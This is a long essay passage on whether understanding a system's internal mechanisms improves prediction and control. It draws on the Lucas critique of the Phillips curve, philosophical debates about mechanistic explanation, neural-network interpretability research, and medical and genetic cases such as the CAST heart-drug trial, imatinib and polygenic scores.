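A tester who keeps the dial between 0 and 10 can take a million readings without learning which device has the limiter. Each reading is equally likely with or without a limiter, so a tester who starts with even odds that a given device has one will still have even odds at the end. Someone who opens the second device and sees the limiter can predict the 20 without turning the dial past 10.

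Friedman wrote that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many others do too. He suggested choosing among them by simplicity and by how widely and precisely each one predicts. Simplicity favours plain doubling, which is correct for the first device but not the second.

An obvious objection is that the tester could just turn the dial to 15. Where possible, this is a good answer, because one reading gives the result, takes less work than opening the case, and does not require the tester to understand the parts. Anyone who defends looking inside needs to explain why another test would not do just as well.

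Sometimes a test is impossible to run. An economist cannot put a country through twenty years of high inflation to see how people react. In other cases, there are too many possibilities to test. A device with ten dials, each with 100 positions, has 10²⁰ settings, and a tester who took a billion readings a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Testing a random sample of settings would show roughly how often the device fails, but it could easily miss a rare failure. People who test large neural networks face a similar problem.

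Other tests are too dangerous to run. Suppose the limiter is a safety valve on a boiler. To learn from the boiler's behaviour alone whether the valve opens in time, an engineer would have to raise the pressure to a dangerous level, and the boiler might burst if the valve did not open. The engineer can instead remove the valve, examine it and test it separately.

A tester may also never think of the right test. The readings from 0 to 10 give no reason to try higher settings rather than, say, a different room temperature. Someone who has seen the limiter knows to test higher settings. Inspection and testing then work together, because the test also shows whether the limiter does what it seems to do.

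That confirmation is needed because an inspection can mislead. The limiter it finds might be disconnected. Finding no limiter in the first device does not prove that the device doubles every number, since another part might fail at a setting of 40. Researchers can create the same ambiguity in a neural network by training it on examples that fit two rules equally well.

### When a policy changes the pattern

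The limiter was in the second device from the start. In an economy, the relevant parts can change because somebody acts on a prediction.

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to almost a century of British data, which showed that wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Others drew a similar curve for prices, and in 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow labelled theirs a "menu of choice" between unemployment and stable prices. Economists usually say that many in their field came to think a government could keep unemployment low if it accepted more inflation, though Marcos Picchio notes in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* that some historians dispute this account.

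Friedman attacked the idea in a 1968 lecture by explaining how the pattern arises. When a government increases the money supply, people spend more and prices rise before wages catch up. Labour becomes cheaper for employers relative to the prices they charge, so they want to hire. Workers still judge their pay by the old prices, so they think they are better paid and accept the jobs. Once they notice prices have risen, they demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to its former level. Friedman thought the first effects would last between two and five years. Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and people come to expect inflation if a government keeps repeating the policy.

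In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas generalised the point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, with an argument now called the Lucas critique. Forecasters' models contained fixed numbers estimated from past data, such as how much output rises with inflation. These numbers summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, which in turn depend on government policy. A change of policy can therefore change the numbers.

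His model of the Phillips curve shows how this happens. Each seller sees the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. If their price goes up, it may be because more people want the product, which is a reason to produce more, or because all prices are rising, which is not. They assume it is a bit of both. Adding up all the sellers gives

output above its trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

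Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own product has become relatively more expensive, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market. Lucas derives θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

Suppose θβ = 0.5, and inflation has varied around 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. A statistician who compares past output with past inflation will find that

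output above trend (in %) = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

This equation fits well. In a year with 4% inflation, it correctly predicts that output is 1% above trend. If a government then raises inflation to 6% permanently, the equation predicts 2% of extra output every year. But once people expect 6%, the extra output is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, and only the higher inflation remains. More data from the years of 2% inflation would not have prevented this error, just as more readings between 0 and 10 would not have revealed the limiter.

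The slope can change as well. Let β = 1 and σ² = τ², so that θ = 0.5. If the new policy makes inflation more erratic and σ² triples, θ falls to 0.25. Sellers now attribute more of each price rise to general inflation, so they respond half as much.

Lucas also calculated how large such errors could be in a study of tax credits for investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much more equipment firms want when the government subsidises it in this way, on the assumption that firms expect every credit to be permanent. Governments often intend these credits as a temporary boost, and a firm that expects one to end has a strong reason to buy at once. Lucas took a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. With a cost of capital of r = 0.14 a year and depreciation of d = 0.15, the ratio of its effect to Hall and Jorgenson's estimate is

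[1 + r + (1 − d)/5] / (r + d) = 1.31/0.29 ≈ 4.5.

The ratio is about 7 for a credit that is frequent but always short-lived. These figures come from a model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected more realistic delays to reduce the 4.5 figure somewhat. Even so, an error of this kind could make a policy's effect several times stronger than its designers intended.

### Does knowing the structure improve forecasts?

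Lucas called the success of forecasters using the existing models unquestioned, but argued that it had little to do with whether their equations described a stable structure. The forecasters refitted their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947, and adjusted their forecasts for recent errors. The Wharton model's operators issued better forecasts than the published equations produced alone. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott found that a statistical method that lets a model's parameters drift over time also did well at short-term forecasting, compared with fairly sophisticated methods that hold them fixed.

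This evidence favours Friedman's 1953 position as long as policy stays roughly the same. A forecaster who keeps correcting a fitted relation can do well without knowing why it holds. A structural model, which describes the decisions behind the data, may even do worse because, as in Shmueli's example, it has more quantities to estimate. The Lucas critique gives no reason to expect structural models to forecast better in ordinary times. Lucas thought it mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts. One such occasion is an income tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary. People keep up their spending while their after-tax income drops, so the old relation between income and spending fails at once.

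The best-known success for the other side is Friedman's warning that inflation would not keep unemployment down. In the American recession of 1973 to 1975, inflation and unemployment rose together, contrary to the simple Phillips curve. Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, quoted by Picchio, call Friedman's prediction "one of the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting by a macroeconomist". It is impressive because he made it while the old pattern still seemed to hold. But this is only one episode, and oil prices also rose steeply in those years, which can raise both inflation and unemployment. The episode supports Friedman's mechanism but does not show that structural models generally forecast better.

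Picchio also points out that Friedman broke the rule from his 1953 essay that nobody should test a theory by the realism of its assumptions. In 1968 the Phillips curve was predicting what its users wanted it to predict, but Friedman criticised it for assuming that workers' expectations about prices do not adjust. A defender of the curve could have cited the essay in reply. Under its rule, economists would have had to wait for the curve's predictions to fail before they could object to it.

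### Control, and the dispute about realism

Instrumentalists think of theories as tools, but tools have different uses. In *Problems with Realism in Economics*, Hausman (1998) contrasts a barometer, which helps people anticipate the weather, with a hammer, which helps them change things. To control an outcome, people need to know its causes, not just the stable correlations that prediction requires. The Phillips curve, for example, was useful for prediction for a time, but the correlation broke down when governments used it to set policy.

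A more exact reason to look for mechanisms is that someone who knows a causal mechanism knows which relations will still hold after which changes, and can therefore keep predicting after an intervention. A relation is invariant under an intervention if it still holds afterwards. In Lucas's model, the fitted link between inflation and output is not invariant under a change in average inflation, but the link between output and unexpected inflation is. Similarly, in Skinner's chain, the law that connects deprivation with drinking fails if a drug removes an animal's thirst without giving it water. A psychologist who knows that thirst produces the drinking can foresee this.

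No relation stays the same under every change. Lucas expected β to stay fairly stable, but it depends on things such as how easily firms can store their products, so a new technology could alter it. He also held that economists can predict how people will respond to a rule that everyone understands, but that no model can predict their response to a series of arbitrary and unannounced decisions. Knowledge of a mechanism is most valuable the first time somebody makes a particular change. If governments had raised and lowered average inflation many times before, a statistician could have estimated the usual result from the record without knowing the mechanism.

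Realists in the philosophy of science, as Hausman describes them, think science aims to discover the truth about its subject, including the parts nobody can observe, as well as to predict and control. They hold that claims about those parts are true or false, that the unobservable things true theories refer to exist, and that people can have good evidence about them. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets far more accurately than Aristotle's system of nested crystal spheres, but nobody could explain how its epicycles, small circles added to larger ones, could fit among solid spheres. A realist had to take that problem seriously, while an instrumentalist, who values theories only for prediction and control, could ignore it.

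The case for looking inside does not depend on realism. In his argument about the car, Hausman grants that only predictions matter, and Lucas's argument concerns the effects of policies. An instrumentalist therefore has a reason to look inside a system whenever the available tests leave out conditions that matter or somebody plans to change the system. If people have tested a system in every condition it will meet and nobody wants to change it, an instrumentalist would not look inside, but a realist still might.

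These arguments leave open how far inside a system to look. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that evidence about the brain cannot refute economic models, because those models make no assumptions about the brain. Picchio answers that the Phillips curve did not include workers' beliefs either, yet those beliefs explained why it failed. He claims only that evidence about the brain might turn out to be relevant. Friedman needed to know what workers expected but nothing about their neurons.

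## How much internal detail should an explanation contain?

Friedman explained the Phillips curve in terms of workers' expectations, without describing their brain cells or molecules. Some philosophers argue that such detail often makes an explanation worse. Others argue that a model with no internal parts explains nothing, however well it predicts. Researchers who study neural networks must also choose how much detail to include, because they can describe a network by its individual weights, its circuits or patterns across many neurons.

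### Against explaining from the smallest parts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an example in 1975. A board has a square hole and a round hole, each one inch wide. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg and the board are rigid, and the diagonal of the peg's face is about 1.33 inches, so its corners hit the rim of the round hole. A physicist with enough computing power could deduce the same result from the position and speed of every atom. Putnam thought this calculation would explain the result badly or not at all, because it would bury the peg's size, shape and rigidity among a huge number of irrelevant facts. It would also cover only this peg, while the geometrical explanation covers pegs of wood, steel or ice.

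However, the geometrical explanation assumes rigidity. Anyone who wants to know when an ice peg will start to slip through the round hole needs to know something about ice.

Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in 1974 about the "special sciences", meaning every science except basic physics. He used the example of Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. Money can also be paper, shells or entries in a bank's records, and these have nothing physical in common that makes them money. So no law of physics corresponds to Gresham's law, even though every payment is a physical event.

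Many philosophers reasoned in the same way about the mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* describes. They argued that if very different physical systems can have the same mental states, then studying one of them in detail, such as the human brain, will not reveal what those states fundamentally are, so psychology can proceed without neuroscience.

Fodor accepted that the laws of the special sciences have exceptions, and he expected lower-level sciences to explain them. For example, Gresham's law, that bad money drives good money out of circulation, fails when nobody can tell the metal in the better coins from the metal in the worse ones. An economist has to learn something about metals and eyesight to explain why.

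In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed a test for the right amount of detail. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and it pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make the pigeon peck but was not needed, because it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Being coloured was needed but not enough, because the pigeon ignores blue things. Being red was both needed and enough, and Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect.

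Proportionality can also favour the narrower description. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, the proportional cause would be scarlet. A single peck at scarlet doesn't show whether the bird responds to all reds or only to that shade, so someone has to show it other shades. Proportionality also gives odd results when applied strictly. If a tickle under the chin makes the pigeon peck too, then "it saw red or felt a tickle" fits the effect more closely than "it saw red", but few people would call that a better explanation.

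### The mechanists' requirement

Putnam's explanation leaves out the atoms, but it still names the properties of the peg and board that produce the result. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that every explanation in neuroscience must likewise identify what produces the phenomenon. In their view, a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or properties, and its equations to the causal relations among them.

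One of their test cases is a model of finger movements that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and H. Bunz published in 1985. People who wag both index fingers slowly can settle into either of two patterns. The fingers can mirror each other, pointing inward together and then outward together, or they can move in parallel like windscreen wipers. At high speed only the mirror pattern is stable, and people who start in parallel slip into it without meaning to. The model describes this with one equation:

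dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here φ is how far apart the fingers are in their cycles, with 0° for the mirror pattern and 180° for the parallel one. The left side is how fast φ changes. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up.

Both sines are zero at 0° and at 180°, so either pattern can continue if nothing disturbs it. But real fingers always wobble a little. If φ differs from 180° by a small amount d, then d changes at a rate of about (a − 4b)d. When b/a is above 1/4, this rate has the opposite sign to d, so the wobble dies away. Below 1/4, the wobble grows until the fingers reach the mirror pattern. Near 0° the rate is −(a + 4b)d, so the mirror pattern is stable at every speed.

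The equation also predicts that people who have switched will not switch back when they slow down, because the mirror pattern is stable at low speeds too. Just before the switch, a − 4b is close to zero, so the fingers should take longer to recover from a nudge and wobble more. *Movement Coordination* (2009) lists both as effects experimenters can look for, and calls the model probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement.

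This is an explanation by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, because anyone can deduce the switch from a general law and the starting conditions. Kaplan and Craver's standard excludes it because, as Zednik (2011) points out in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, φ and b/a both refer to observable features of the movement rather than to the nerves and muscles that produce it.

Defenders of such models, including the philosopher Anthony Chemero, answer that the equation does more than summarise data, because it also covers situations nobody has yet produced. Zednik thinks this misses the point of the complaint. The equation applies because two moving fingers behave like a pair of coupled oscillators, but it doesn't show which other systems do. Suppose an injury cuts the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of a patient's brain. Nothing in the equation stands for those fibres, so it cannot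 predict whether the patient's fingers will still switch. Someone who knew how the brain links the two hands might be able to predict this.

Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue against the requirement itself. On their account, mechanistic explanation combines decomposition, which breaks a behaviour into simpler operations, with localisation, which assigns each operation to a part. They claim that neuroscience contains good explanations of large brain systems for which both steps fail. If so, mechanists must either accept that some explanations are not mechanistic or broaden the meaning of "mechanistic" to include them.

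Brain parts interact heavily and do different things in different contexts. People often infer from this that decomposition fails, but Burnston (2021) argues in *Getting over Atomism* that these facts alone don't show it. Even if Silberstein and Chemero are right about some explanations in neuroscience, that would not answer the complaint against the finger equation, which is that its variables describe the behaviour it is supposed to explain, whereas Putnam's shape and rigidity cause the result.

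A model can use equations of this kind and still describe a mechanism. Zednik finds examples in work on how infants reach for hidden objects and on how a simulated agent tells shapes apart. *Ecological Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* presents a rival model of rhythmic movement whose elements are meant to represent real parts of the process, including the information people perceive as they move.

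### More detail, or more relevant detail?

Critics also read Kaplan and Craver as claiming that the more detail a model includes, the better it explains, but Craver has denied this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he pointed out that he had already accepted that a complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out.

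In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller answer, which Kohar summarises in *mechanistic explanatory texts* as "more relevant details". They treat an explanation as the answer to a question about a contrast, such as why P happened instead of P′. In their account, the complete mechanism for that contrast contains all and only the factors in the system relevant to the difference between P and P′.

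An explanation of why a kettle switched off instead of continuing to boil has to include the steam, the metal strip and the switch. An explanation of why it switched off after three seconds of boiling instead of ten also has to include the thickness of the strip and the width of the steam channel. The colour of the casing is irrelevant to both.

This brings the mechanists close to Yablo, since both now want an explanation to leave out whatever makes no difference. It also helps answer the philosopher Arnon Levy, whom Kohar quotes. Levy argued in 2014 that mechanists had no category for a deliberately sketchy model, and so treated a famous set of equations for the nerve impulse as unfinished. On Craver and Kaplan's revised view, a model is complete if it omits only what is irrelevant to its question. But the right amount of detail then depends on the question, so nobody can specify it for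 a brain or a neural network in general.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

In May 2025, a guest essay argued that large neural networks are too complex for explanations of this kind. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) also claims that the field has a poor record, but its argument from complexity would matter even if the record were better. It runs roughly as follows:

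1. The weights of an advanced model fill a file of several terabytes.
2. People can grasp and use an explanation only if it is short, ideally about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model could do the same job.
4. So a graspable explanation must leave a great deal out, and it will tend to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers.
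5. Rare cases are often where the dangers lie.
6. So researchers who care about safety should not try to build up an explanation from neurons and circuits. They should start from high-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they study the weather without tracing molecules.

A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so the compression in step 2 would be extreme. For step 3, AI Frontiers cites a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago. For step 4, it cites the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that people looking for explanations search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

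However, the size of a file is a poor measure of how much there is to explain. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit of about 50,000 weights in its first five layers that detects curves. Early neurons respond to fine stripes, later ones combine these into short lines, and still later ones combine the lines into curves. Many of the neurons do the same job at different angles, so one description covers them all. One of the researchers then followed this account to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand. It responded to test images in much the same way as the original, which suggests that a few sentences had captured most of what the 50,000 weights do. The two detectors still differed slightly, and those differences could include the kind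 of rare case that AI Frontiers warns about.

### Does one explanation have to cover the whole network?

Steps 2 and 3 assume that a single short explanation has to cover everything the model does. A printed dictionary shows why this is too demanding. A paragraph can explain that the dictionary lists words in alphabetical order and gives each word's meaning after it. The paragraph can't contain all the definitions, but a reader who doubts one can look it up. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model completes one sentence about Dallas without claiming to explain the rest of the model.

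Kästner and Crook give a similar answer to the worry about complexity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, too many to inspect one at a time. Researchers look for patterns that involve many weights and recur throughout the network, and software may eventually do some of the searching. Researchers can also gain something useful without explaining every pattern down to the weights.

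Short explanations of separate parts work well once someone knows which part to look at. Safety claims are often harder to support because they cover every input, as in "this model will never help anyone make a poison". To support that claim with separate explanations, researchers would need to have found every circuit that could produce such help, and they could miss one they didn't think to look for. This is a serious difficulty, and it is the only part of AI Frontiers' argument that remains. But it applies just as much to tests of behaviour, which also reveal only the cases somebody tried.

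Knowledge of internals can also help people understand a rare case. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook write that ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond to both pictures of a thing and its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images. Anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have found the mistake with one photograph, without knowing about the neurons. As with the limiter in the sealed device, the internal finding is useful because it suggests which test to run.

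### Can a high-level explanation be mechanistic?

An AI Frontiers essay recommends representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic work. Researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change how the model behaves. The essay's author has worked on the method and reports using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge.

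Whether representation engineering is an alternative to mechanistic interpretability depends on what "mechanistic" means. Kästner and Crook note that the researchers who introduced the method contrasted the two because they took mechanistic interpretability to mean breaking a network down into circuits. Kästner and Crook use the term more broadly and include representation engineering. Machamer and colleagues' definition supports the broader use because it doesn't limit the size of a mechanism's parts. For example, a meteorologist who explains rain by a cold front pushing warm air upward is describing a mechanism, even if the explanation leaves out molecules.

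AI Frontiers also points out that models often keep most of their behaviour when engineers remove whole layers. It concludes that single components reveal much less than how they are organised. This is a reason for caution about studying neurons one at a time, but the definition of a mechanism already includes the organisation of its parts.

Some high-level findings fall short of a mechanism. If adding a steering vector makes a model more honest, the researchers know that the vector has an effect, but not which later steps produce the honest answer. Machamer and colleagues would call this explanation a sketch. An engineer who only wants the model to be more honest may not need to know those steps.

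Step 4 creates a problem for the essay's own proposal, because a pattern labelled "honesty" is also a short description of something complicated and will also leave out rare cases. Fodor expected the exceptions to high-level laws to have lower-level explanations, which suggests that someone worried about exceptions will sometimes need more detail. AI Frontiers could reply that engineers can use these patterns to check and adjust a model automatically, without anyone having to keep an explanation in mind, but software could also monitor circuits automatically. The better starting point is therefore whichever description misses fewer important cases. Researchers can partly measure this with causal abstraction, a formal method that compares how a network and a simpler description of it respond to interventions.

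### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, finds it odd that AI researchers should give up on understanding their systems because they are complex, when biologists have not given up on living things. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things.

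These properties help less than they seem to. People designed the training procedure, but nobody designed the curve detector or the path from Dallas to Austin. Deterministic systems can also be hard to understand. Cryptographers build small, closed and fully deterministic programs that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. Potts's comparison is stronger if it is about access. Kästner and Crook point out that a network's makers know its training data and every weight, can run almost any experiment on it exactly, and can choose to build networks that are easier to study. A neuroscientist has none of these advantages with a brain, and neither does an outside researcher if the company that owns the network keeps the weights secret.

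Kästner and Crook also think researchers should copy the way biologists organise their work. Much research on explaining AI produces separate tools for separate questions. One tool, LIME, fits a simple model around a single decision to show which parts of the input affected it most. Kästner and Crook argue that such results do not together explain how the whole system works, just as electrical recordings from the scalp do not reveal the brain's structure.

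The curve study combined several methods that made up for one another's weaknesses. The researchers first generated images that strongly activated each neuron and used them to sort the neurons into families. They then traced the connections back towards the input. Natural photographs confirmed that the neurons responded to curves, but the neurons might still have been detecting particular curved objects. Artificial curves with different colours and fillings ruled that out, and the researchers used the hand-built detector to test the whole account.

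This approach takes a lot of time and skill, and Kästner and Crook accept that it may be worth the effort only when mistakes would be serious. They hope that findings about one network will carry over to others. Otherwise, developers might replace a model before researchers finish explaining it.

Ezequiel López-Rubio and Emanuele Ratti argued in *Data Science and Molecular Biology* (2021) that biologists have to trade explanation against prediction. A molecular biologist's model of a mechanism has to be simple enough for people to follow how the parts produce the result. Machine-learning models predict better as they take in more data and more variables, but each added variable makes it harder for a biologist to turn the model into an explanation people can follow. López-Rubio and Ratti found the same trade-off in the publications of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a project that catalogued genetic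 changes in tumours. Shmueli showed that a simple model can predict better when data are scarce, whereas their argument concerns cases where plentiful data favour models too large to follow.

López-Rubio and Ratti asked what a predictive model can teach biologists about cells, not how the model itself works. Kästner and Crook hope that learning how a model works will also help biologists learn about cells, because researchers who understand a network's internal structure could rebuild it in a form that people can follow. The curve detector shows that a circuit with many weights can still be simple to describe. But it is a small part of an image classifier, and people already had a word for curves. A large language model may rely on patterns that nobody has named yet.

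## What has the study of mechanisms yielded in medicine, genetics and neuroscience?

Doctors often choose a treatment because they think they know how a disease works, and a trial then shows whether it helps patients. This gives medicine a record of mechanistic claims checked against results. Geneticists have tried predicting traits on a large scale without relying on mechanisms, and two neuroscientists have tested their field's methods on a machine that engineers already understood.

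### A heart drug and a leukaemia drug

After a heart attack, the lower chambers of the heart often contract too early. Patients with many of these early beats are more likely to die suddenly from an abnormal heart rhythm. In the 1980s many cardiologists reasoned that the early beats set off the fatal rhythms, so a drug that suppressed the beats should save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the early beats well.

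The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this reasoning in 1987. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six early beats an hour. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out whose early beats they suppressed, and then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared only patients in whom the drugs had already produced the effect the mechanism required.

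NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Abnormal rhythms, which cardiologists had expected the drugs to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and continued with a third drug, moricizine. They now tried to recruit patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the moricizine part also ended early because more patients died on the drug, even though it suppressed the early beats.

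The usual explanation is that these drugs slow the electrical signal crossing the heart, and that in muscle that is scarred or short of blood this slowing can start a fatal rhythm. The drugs may have prevented some deaths by suppressing early beats while causing more in another way, so CAST does not prove that early beats are harmless.

Chronic myeloid leukaemia begins when two chromosomes in a blood-forming cell exchange pieces. The exchange produces the Philadelphia chromosome, which carries a fused gene for an enzyme called BCR-ABL. This enzyme keeps white blood cells multiplying. In 1990 researchers gave mice a similar leukaemia by putting the gene into their bone marrow. Imatinib, now used to treat the leukaemia by blocking BCR-ABL, came from a search at the company Ciba-Geigy for compounds that block a different enzyme, according to *Exploring the chemotherapeutic potential of currently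 used kinase inhibitors*. Chemists there noticed that one compound also acted on ABL. Because they knew BCR-ABL's role in the leukaemia, they recognised that this side effect was worth pursuing and modified the compound to block BCR-ABL.

*Recommendations of the Canadian Consensus Group* describes the IRIS trial, which randomly assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients to imatinib or to a combination of interferon and cytarabine. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient received. After a median of 19 months, tests found no cells with the Philadelphia chromosome in 73.8% of the imatinib group and 8.5% of the other group, according to *From fatal disease to functional cure*, a review of the drug's history.

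This figure alone could not rule out another CAST, because the disappearance of the chromosome is an intermediate sign, like the disappearance of early beats, and patients care about how long they live. But later outcomes also favored imatinib. *Imatinib in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* reports that by 18 months, the disease had progressed to its more dangerous phases in significantly fewer patients on the drug. After ten years, about 83% of the imatinib group were alive. We cannot tell from IRIS exactly how many lives the drug saved, because most of the comparison group had switched to it early. However, half of all patients used to die within three to five years, according to *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*, and better general care is unlikely to explain such a large change.

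### When does a mechanism count as evidence?

In 2011, the philosopher Jeremy Howick cited the heart drugs to argue against choosing treatments by mechanistic reasoning, meaning inferring from knowledge of how the body works that a treatment will help patients. He argued that people's knowledge of the steps from treatment to benefit usually has gaps, and that the body may respond in ways those steps leave out. He would still accept such reasoning when it rests on an account that has no important gaps and allows for the body's other responses.

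That condition is hard to apply in advance. A cardiologist in 1985 could trace an unbroken chain from the drug to the early beats to sudden death, and nothing in that chain would show that another pathway was missing. But a list of failures doesn't show how often mechanistic reasoning fails. Many drugs reach a large trial because researchers had a mechanistic reason to try them, so a fair count would include the successes too. It would also need a comparison with drugs that researchers chose without any mechanism in mind.

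Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, such as a correlation, and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. A correlation may come from a common cause, as with the barometer and the rain, and a real mechanism may have no overall effect because another mechanism cancels or outweighs it. Cardiologists before CAST seemed to have both kinds of evidence, but their correlation linked early beats with death, and nobody had yet shown what the drugs did to the death rate.

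Ignaz Semmelweis is a difficult case for this thesis. In 1847 he made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell from about 11% of mothers in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because he had no mechanism they found plausible. The thesis describes their behaviour well, but following it seems to have led to more deaths. Its defenders can answer that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full account of how it works. Semmelweis had such evidence, since doctors came to the ward straight from dissecting corpses, and a colleague whose finger was cut during an autopsy had died of a similar illness. This weaker thesis is reasonable, but it requires much less knowledge than the cardiologists thought they had.

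A large randomised trial also reduces the need for evidence of a mechanism. The trial assigns the treatment at random, so a common cause is unlikely to explain a big difference between the groups. But it measures the effect only in the kind of people who took part.

### Will the result hold for other people?

Daniel Steel argued in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that knowledge of mechanisms helps researchers apply a result from one population to another. He first had to answer the objection that, to know a mechanism works the same way in rats and people, researchers seem to need to know already how it works in people. That knowledge would make the rat studies unnecessary.

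Steel answered that researchers only have to compare the steps where the two species are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but has much less effect on mice. Feeding it to people to find out which animal they resemble would be unethical, but researchers can compare how the three species' livers process the poison and how much it damages their DNA. If every route to the cancer passes through that damage, earlier differences matter only if they change the amount of it, so one measurement late in the chain can replace many earlier ones. Steel judged from this kind of evidence that rats are the better guide to the poison's effect on people.

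Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson replied in 2013 that people rarely know mechanisms well enough to use them to apply results to a new population, and that a mechanism may behave differently there. Steel's method checks for such differences only at the steps researchers thought to compare.

After CAST, doctors also avoided flecainide in patients with many other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went beyond the evidence, because the trial had enrolled an unusually high-risk group. Deciding who else faces the danger requires some idea of how the drug kills. If it does so by slowing signals through damaged muscle, patients without such damage may be safer, though only data on those patients can show whether they are.

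Imatinib has had similar results in at least one other population. *Long-term outcomes of frontline imatinib therapy for chronic myeloid leukemia in China* reports that tests eventually found no Philadelphia chromosome in 82.6% of patients. In IRIS, the figure was 87% after five years. The comparison is rough because the two studies followed patients for different lengths of time, but the mechanism gives reason to expect similar results, since patients in both populations have the same fused gene.

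### Predicting traits without a mechanism

Most common diseases and traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds these effects together:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ.

Here xⱼ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of variant j that a person carries, and βⱼ is a weight. Researchers can estimate the weights without knowing what any variant does in the body. They use genome-wide association studies, which examine the DNA of very large numbers of people and test each variant for a correlation with the trait.

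Many of the variants in a genetic score have no effect on the trait. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so an inactive variant is often inherited along with a nearby active one, and a study can pick up the inactive variant as a marker. Suppose the correlation between the marker and the active variant is 0.9 in the population studied but 0.4 in another population, where different stretches of DNA are common. The share of the trait's variation that the marker accounts for is proportional to the square of that correlation, so it falls from 81% to 16% of what the active variant would account for. A score built from such markers would be about a fifth as accurate in the second population, even though the active variants have the same effect in both.

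Measured losses can be just as large. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues studied scores built from mainly European data for 17 traits, such as body measurements and blood counts. The scores were 4.9 times less accurate in African populations and 2.5 times less accurate in East Asian ones, according to *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*, a paper on the language of clinical genetics. The same paper describes a comparison by Duncan and colleagues in which a score's typical effect size in people of African ancestry was 42% of that in matched samples of European ancestry. In February 2023, 95.2% of participants in genome-wide association studies were still European.

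Broken markers explain only part of the loss. Variants that matter in one population may be rare in another, and the same variant may have a different effect in a different environment. Genotyping arrays, the chips that laboratories use to read a chosen set of variants, also add distortion. De La Vega and Bustamante (2018), in *Polygenic risk scores*, point to biases in the arrays' design.

Polygenic scores fail as Lucas's critique would suggest, because a correlation that holds in one setting weakens in another. But there are remedies besides knowledge of mechanisms. *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores* notes that scores improve when researchers develop and test them on people of several ancestries. This requires more varied data but no new biology. Researchers could also replace the markers with the variants that actually affect the trait,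 for which they would need to know which variants those are, but not how each one acts inside a cell.

### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

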